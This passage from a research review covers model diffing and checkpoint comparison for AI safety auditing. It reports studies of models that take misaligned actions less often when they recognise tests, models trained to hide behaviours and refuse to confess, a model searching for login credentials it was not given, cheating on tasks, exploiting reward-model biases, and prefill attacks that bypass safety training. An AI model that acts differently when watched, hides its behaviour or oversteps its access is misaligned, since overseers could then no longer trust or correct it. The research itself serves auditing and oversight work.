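Better single answers may not require the full loss of variety. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had the base model Qwen3-4B write solutions to 120 contest problems, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed. Replacing about 4% of tokens this way raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. With 256 tries, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. The method requires running both models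 at every step, so Zhang and colleagues use it to find where the gain comes from, not as a practical way to generate answers.

### Telling a lost ability from a hidden one

A model that fails once may lack an ability or may just use it unreliably. Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* by having base models try to fix software bugs after seeing the first few steps of another model's attempt. MiMo-V2.5's base model fixed 38% of 500 bugs on an average try and 59% at least once in eight tries, but only 16% on all eight. Qwen3-30B's base model fixed 24% at least once in eight tries and none on all eight. A large gap between the share of bugs fixed at least once and the share fixed every time suggests that the model has the ability but uses it unreliably.

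Such counts can understate or overstate a model's ability. A model that fails 1,024 times in a row could still have a true success rate as high as about 0.3%. A model can also succeed by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform guessing would find the right one within 256 tries 23% of the time. Checking the reasoning as well as the answer helps rule out lucky guesses.

Changing the prompt can reveal a hidden ability without changing the weights. Zhang and colleagues made their base model begin each solution with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word. That alone raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 13.2%, so the base model must already have been able to perform somewhat better than it had shown. Replacing later tokens with the trained model's gives weaker evidence of hidden ability, because the trained model then determines part of the solution.

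Researchers can also look for information inside the model that does not reach its answers. Naboulsi trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of Tülu 3 8B as it wrote citations. On new questions, the classifier ranked an invented citation as more suspect than a real one 89% of the time, so the activations contain information that separates the two. This doesn't show that the model knows which citations are fake, and a classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance.

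Retraining is harder to interpret because SFT that restores calibration or variety may have either uncovered an old ability or taught a new one. A fairer test would train the model on data with no examples of the missing ability and check whether it returns anyway.

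## When the difference between checkpoints carries values

Methods that push a model away from an earlier or weaker one rely on the same inference: the earlier model behaves worse, so moving away from it improves behavior. That inference needs four premises:

1. The earlier model is worse in the respect that matters.
2. That respect dominates the difference between the two models, or the rest of the difference is harmless.
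3. The difference is larger than the random variation between training runs.
4. The direction keeps its meaning when a developer extends it or applies it to new prompts.

Suppose a model's value to its developer, V, depends on traits x₁, x₂ and so on, such as accuracy, caution and length. A small step along the difference changes V by approximately

> ΔV ≈ Σ (∂V/∂xᵢ) · Δxᵢ

where Δxᵢ is how much trait i differs between the models, and ∂V/∂xᵢ is what the developer gains or loses per unit of that trait. A benchmark for one trait establishes the sign of one term. The step helps only if the whole sum is positive, including the terms nobody measured. Chance adds something to every Δxᵢ that another training run would not reproduce, and the approximation can fail for large steps or on prompts where the traits change differently.

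### When the later checkpoint is the worse one

The most direct way to test whether a model got better or worse is to exaggerate the change and look. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) does this at every token with

> logits_amplified = logits_after + α(logits_after − logits_before)

This is the same rule as extrapolation during generation, with w = 1 + α, but here the purpose is to find faults.

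In one experiment, Goodfire fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on medical advice, some of it deliberately bad. Such narrow training can make a model harmful in unrelated areas, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Goodfire then prompted the model as a user who was fed up with their husband and wanted advice. When 5% of the training advice was bad, about 1 answer in 10,000 was harmful. Amplification at α = 0.3 raised the rate to 1 in 30. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer, a tester would need about 30,000 ordinary samples but only 89 amplified ones. The judge model that labeled the answers was fairly strict, though. It labeled advice to get a gun as harmful, but also a suggestion to build a friendship with the husband before leaving.

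The second experiment used a real training run. Goodfire gave OLMo 2 1B a mildly harmful request, to say something hurtful about a birthday party in no more than 50 words. Before reinforcement learning, the model refused in all 50,000 samples. Afterward it complied in 1 of 100. The earlier result is good evidence that the model had complied less than about once in 17,000 samples, which would make the increase at least 170-fold. Here the later checkpoint is the one to avoid, so a method that pushed the model further in the direction of training would make the problem worse.

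Amplification also gave an early warning. After 5% of the run, ordinary sampling produced no compliance in 50,000 attempts, while the amplified model complied in 1 of 25. But this result comes from one request to one small model, and α was 20, a very large setting. Goodfire did not amplify an equally large harmless change, so some of the compliance could come from disrupting the model. The finished model also complied without amplification, so disruption is less likely to be the whole explanation.

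Larger models do not change uniformly for better or worse either. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a report on pre-release tests of that model, and a later system card for Claude Mythos Preview both compare checkpoints. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic took transcripts in which the finished model had misbehaved, cut them off just before the bad action, and had both the pretrained and finished models continue. The finished model cheated on tasks and took overeager actions more often, but deception and destructive actions were modestly less common. Because the transcripts came from the finished model's own failures, the comparison probably exaggerates how much post-training increased such behavior. The decreases are harder to explain that way, though the cut-off transcripts may already have contained hints of misbehavior that the pretrained model continued.

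Better test results can also overstate an improvement. During post-training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 developed stronger internal representations of fake or suspicious content in response to scenarios designed to elicit misaligned actions. On 100 such scenarios, the finished model never took a misaligned action, and in over 80% of cases its output included a remark that the scenario looked like a test. When Anthropic suppressed representations related to being tested, the rate of misaligned actions rose to as much as 8% or 9%, though for most of the representations it stayed at 5% or less. Claude Sonnet 4, the older model, took misaligned actions about 11% of the time with nothing suppressed. So the newer model seems better, but some of the measured gap came from its recognizing tests. A developer who amplified the difference between the two models would also strengthen this tendency to recognize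 tests.

### What else is in the difference

Model diffing is the study of what changed between two models. It can help researchers check whether the intended change dominates, because they can search for differences without first deciding which ones matter.

In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared models using only their answers. They gave each pair of models 1,000 real user prompts, had a third model describe how each pair of answers differed, grouped similar descriptions, and tested the resulting hypotheses on 500 new prompts. One pair consisted of Qwen 2.5 7B and a version fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The comparison revealed the harmful advice and always attributed it to the right model, but the advice appeared in only 3.4% of the test pairs. The fine-tuned model's answers were also much shorter, averaging 68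 tokens compared with 496 for the original.

Someone who guessed which model wrote an answer by looking only for harmful advice would be right 51.7% of the time, and would do far better by looking at length. If a developer built preference pairs from these two models to teach a third model to avoid bad advice, much of what the third model learned would be to write longer answers. Generator bias is therefore a problem even in this pair, where the intended difference is real and serious.

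Ordinary product updates can also make large changes to a model's style. Kempf and colleagues found that between two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the share of answers with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9% and the share with typeset equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%, though neither change was documented.

A comparison can miss the intended change. Kempf and colleagues also examined a Gemma model that other researchers had trained to assume its user is female. Their methods found shorter answers and more factual errors, but not the gender assumption, which rarely showed in answers to the prompts they used. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes a more active search, in which an AI agent writes its own prompts to test its guesses. The agent also missed the gender assumption, but it found that the fine-tuned model wrote shorter answers, showed less of its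 work, and was less likely to say it was an AI when giving safety advice. Google DeepMind's researchers checked several of these differences by hand and thought they were real side effects of the training.

### Features that separate two models

Comparing two models' activations can reveal differences that do not appear in their answers. A crosscoder, which extends the sparse autoencoder to two models, learns one list of features and reconstructs both models' activations from it. A feature needed for only one model should therefore indicate something the other lacks.

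Comparing two checkpoints can turn up differences that aren't real. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) report in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* that their first crosscoder for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B produced thousands of apparently chat-only features, most of which looked like noise. They then measured how much each feature helped reconstruct each model's activations and divided the base model's figure by the chat model's. The ratio should be near 0 for a chat-only feature and near 1 for a shared one. By this measure, most of the supposed chat-only features were present in both models. The crosscoder's training penalized strong activations, and this penalty could erase a feature from the base model's side even when the base model had it.

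Limiting the number of active features in a different way removed the false ones. The remaining chat-only features included several for refusing requests, one for false statements by the user, and one for personal questions about the model's experiences. These are much closer than length or tables to what a developer would call values.

Dumas and colleagues also trained an autoencoder directly on the chat model's activations minus the base model's. They added its reconstruction of the difference to the base model's activations and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. This closed 88% of the gap in predictions, compared with 60% for the crosscoder, even though the autoencoder captured only 82% of the variation in the activation difference. They suggest that some of what it left out is noise with no effect on behavior. The size of an internal difference may therefore be a poor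 guide to how much it affects behavior.

The prompts also affect which features stand out, so the same two checkpoints can appear to differ mainly in formatting or mainly in honesty. Anthropic found that in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the features that grew most on ordinary chat questions mainly represented conversation formatting, such as the colon after the speaker's name. On prompts that tested for sycophancy, features for factual explanation grew, which fits the model's lower sycophancy in behavioral tests.

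Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) extends the approach to models that share neither a history nor an architecture. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) gives the technical details. Its crosscoder reserves one set of features for each model and a third set for both. Ordinary crosscoders favor shared features because one shared feature can help reconstruct both models, and the reserved sets remove that bias.

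Researchers comparing Alibaba's Qwen3 8B with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct found a feature in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Suppressing it led Qwen to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, and amplifying it produced strongly pro-government statements. They also found a feature in Llama for American exceptionalism. Amplifying it produced claims of American superiority, but suppressing it had no notable effect, so it may have little influence on Llama's normal answers. Over five repetitions, the Qwen feature appeared every time and the Llama feature appeared four times.

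The drawback of the reserved sets is more false positives. In artificial data with 102 concepts belonging to only one of two models, the new crosscoder recovered more of them than older designs did, but it also flagged more shared concepts and more features that matched nothing. In real models, a single comparison produces thousands of candidates, and Anthropic expects only a small fraction to correspond to meaningful risks. Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. That is a good argument for an audit, where a person reviews each candidate, but not for training against the whole difference, where nobody filters out the false positives.

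### Traces of the training data

The clearest results in model diffing come from models with narrow training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned to hold false beliefs, give bad advice or show some other known quirk. Their method has three steps:

1. Run the original and fine-tuned models on the first few tokens of 10,000 random web texts.
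2. Average the difference in activations at each position.
3. Translate that average into related words, or add it to the fine-tuned model's activations as it writes.

The texts are unrelated to the fine-tuning, yet the results resemble the training data. For example, a model trained on false facts about baking began to write about cakes when asked for a joke about a physicist. An AI agent with this information identified the general purpose of the training for 91% of the models after at most five exchanges with them. An agent that could only talk to the models did so for 39%, with up to 50 exchanges.

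Minder and colleagues think these traces are a form of overfitting. All the training documents share a topic, so the model can reduce its loss by keeping that topic active constantly. They replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along the traced direction with the original model's. This worsened predictions of the training documents in all three models tested and improved predictions of unrelated text in two of them. Adding even a tenth as much unrelated text to the training data weakened the traces a lot, though in one model it also weakened the false beliefs. Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left little or no trace. Success with narrowly trained models is therefore weak evidence that a similar method would isolate the values in a normal post-training run.

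In *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026) recovered much more detail using predictions alone. Their method, Contrastive Decoding Diffing, starts from an empty text or a single word such as "The", without the usual chat formatting. It applies Goodfire's amplification formula with α = 1 and the cutoff from contrastive decoding. When the opening doesn't establish a subject, the base model's predictions are spread across many possible next words, so what the fine-tuning added has more influence.

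They tested 20 combinations of model and false topic and graded the recovered facts from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 required at least two specific details, such as names or numbers. The method averaged 4 or more in 16 of the 20 cases, while the activation method averaged 2.4 overall. The subtraction helped, since sampling from Qwen3 32B without it averaged only 1.8.

Amplification can also make an accidental feature of the training data look like a central part of what the model was taught. A fictional expert called Dr. Elena Rodriguez appeared in the output for all five topics, as a baking researcher, a drug regulator, a technology executive, a political researcher and a chemist. The language model that wrote the training documents had reused the name, which appeared in 25% to 56% of the documents for four of the topics. For the baking topic, the name appeared in only 0.5% of the documents but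 in 49% of the amplified outputs.

### When the intended change is the largest one

Recent auditing work comes close to directly testing whether one trait dominates the difference. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as deferring too readily to users, and trained them not to confess when asked. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, presented at ICML 2026, applies singular value decomposition to the weight changes in these models and keeps only the strongest component of each changed matrix.

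*SVD on weight differences for model auditing* studies models trained to have a behavior and to hide it. If the behavior is the strongest component of the weight difference and the concealment is weaker, keeping only the strongest component should produce a model that will discuss its behavior. An investigating agent identified the behavior in 85% to 98% of models trained on documents describing it, but in only 18% to 38% of models trained on example conversations. The agent succeeded if at least one of its ten guesses was correct, so as many as nine could be false positives.

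This explanation is unproven. Before their concealment training, document-trained models had also confessed much more often (59% against 10.5%), perhaps because the documents state the behavior in words. Sheshadri and colleagues likewise found document-trained models easier to audit with other tools.

The method failed on a model trained to exploit 52 different biases in a reward model. With one component per matrix, the investigator identified none of the biases, and with two or three components it identified three. Ordinary post-training teaches far more than 52 things, and there is no reason to expect a developer's values to be the strongest component of the resulting change, or to form a single component at all.

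The ICML work also includes a method based on predictions, which amplifies the logit difference to find tokens that normal sampling would almost never produce. It did about as well as the weight method, and it also worked when a model with a safety prompt replaced the base model as the reference.

### Differences that come from chance

Two models can appear to differ because their answers are sampled at random. To test whether this misled its agent, Google DeepMind gave the agent two copies of the same model, so any difference it reported would be false. The agent reported few. Its instructions were to assume the models were identical until it had strong evidence otherwise, which presumably helped.

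However, identical copies have identical weights, so this control doesn't measure variation between training runs. If a developer trained the same model twice on the same data in a different order, the two results would differ, and a good diffing tool should detect the difference even though it would not be evidence about values. Repeating Anthropic's crosscoder has a similar limit, because it tests whether the tool gives consistent results on two fixed models, not whether training those models again would produce the same features.

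Random variation matters most when the intended change is small, as between nearby checkpoints, and in methods such as autoguidance that need the gap in quality to be larger than the random variation. But a difference that recurs is not necessarily one the developer wanted. Dr. Elena Rodriguez appeared in four models from three families, with 1 to 32 billion weights. This is good evidence that she came from the data rather than chance, but she is irrelevant to every fact the training was meant to teach.

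### Extending the direction

A change that is good in moderation can be bad in excess. When Anthropic applied Goodfire's amplification to Claude Sonnet 4.5, using either an early snapshot or Claude Sonnet 4 as the earlier model, the most notable effect outside the tests for misbehavior was bluntness. The amplified model sometimes responded to a user's factual mistake by offering a "reality check". Training had reduced sycophancy, and pushing further in the same direction made the model rude. In the sum at the start of this section, the value of that change to the developer went from positive to negative.

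The same vector can also have opposite effects at different strengths. In Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic studied a feature for unsafe and risky code in a session where the model searched for login credentials it had not been given. Suppressing the feature made the model do the task by ordinary means. Strengthening it also reduced the search, because the model recognized the danger and refused. In some other situations, moderate strengthening increased bad actions and further strengthening reduced them. The effects of individual features also changed during post-training, so a direction measured at one checkpoint may have a different effect at another.

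For this reason, Goodfire recommends using amplification to find rare behaviors, not to estimate how common they are. An amplified model is a different model, so its faults only suggest where to look for faults in the unamplified one.

### Later tokens and unfamiliar prompts

Training can change the beginning of an answer much more than the rest. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (2026), Bach, Nguyen and colleagues gave harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B and measured the KL divergence from the aligned version to the base model at each of the first 19 tokens. The divergence fell from about 1.8 at the start to about 0.5 later. An attacker who forces an answer to begin with compliant words can therefore bypass the part that safety training changed most.

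Bach and colleagues attribute this decline to training itself. They argue that early tokens influence everything that follows and so receive a stronger learning signal than later ones. Some of the decline may be harmless, though. Once an answer has begun with a refusal, even a base model will probably continue it, so training has less to change.

To find what remains of the base model, they counted "base-favored tokens", to which the base model assigns a higher probability than the aligned model does. They found about 45 for harmful requests and 30 for harmless ones at early positions, and about 35 and 25 at later positions. The most common were an end-of-text marker, line breaks, brackets and other formatting, with hardly any openly harmful words.

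They interpret these tokens as signs of incomplete safety training, but the definition only weakly supports that. Both models' probabilities add up to one, so any difference makes some tokens base-favored, and two identical models would have none. The count therefore measures where the models differ and doesn't show that training stopped too soon. For the counts, they also compared a Llama 3.1 base model with a Llama 3 chat model, so some of the difference could come from the change of version.

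Their intervention is more persuasive, because lowering the probability of base-favored tokens throughout the answer made the model far more resistant to attacks that force its opening words. Most scores on ordinary tests changed by less than 2 points, although a score for recognizing toxic text fell by almost 5. Moving away from the base model can therefore help where training changed too little, even when most of the affected tokens are formatting.

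The pattern also affects methods that score whole answers. Suppose the divergence is 1.8 at each of the first five tokens and 0.5 at each of the next 195. The first five tokens, which determine whether the answer is a refusal, would then contribute 9 to the total, and the rest about 98. If much of the later divergence concerns formatting, the log-ratio of a long answer could depend more on formatting than on the refusal.

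### Practical checks

A developer can test for many of these problems before relying on a difference. The first check is to reverse the labels, or to change the sign of the step when working with logits or weights. Suppose a score changes by F in the original direction and by R in the reverse. If both changes are small, (F − R)/2 estimates the effect of the direction, and (F + R)/2 estimates the effect of making any such change. In Geng and colleagues' test of an 8B model's answers against a 3B model's, F was 0.4 and R was −0.7, so the direction added about 0.55 points and training itself lowered the score by about 0.15. If both directions help equally, as nearly happened when Lee and colleagues sorted reasoning traces by correctness, the labels did not cause the gain. If the reversed model is no longer usable, its score may only measure the damage done by the change.

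Repeating the training with another random seed shows how much of the difference is reproducible. Suppose each run moves the weights by a shared change m plus a random change of its own, and that these are all perpendicular, with random changes of equal length n. The cosine similarity between the two runs' task vectors is then

> m² / (m² + n²)

which is also the shared change's portion of each vector's squared length. A cosine of 0.8 would mean that 80% is shared, and a cosine of 0.1 would mean that the direction is mostly noise. Two runs can also learn the same behavior through different weights, so it is worth checking whether their log-ratios agree on new answers. Using different data or different teacher models in the second run would help expose accidents that two runs on the same data would share.

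A third check is to compare the result with a neutral change of the same size. When Anthropic suppressed ten randomly chosen features in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model took no misaligned actions, so the increase in such actions from suppressing test-related features was not just a result of disturbing the model. Minder and colleagues used differences between pairs of the base model's activations as a control, because a completely random vector may have almost no effect when the network is insensitive to most such directions. A good control for training data keeps everything except the trait. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tests its auditing method on pairs of models that differ only in whether they have a hidden behavior.

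Finally, the developer should measure traits that nobody meant to change. Earlier experiments found unwanted changes in length, formatting, refusals, sycophancy, calibration and variety, so these are obvious candidates. An open-ended search with a diffing tool can suggest others, but each finding needs a separate test on new prompts. Even then, if a tool returns 1,000 possible differences and none is real, about 50 will pass a test with a 5% false-positive rate. Measuring rare behaviors also takes many samples from the unamplified model, as in Goodfire's test with medical advice.
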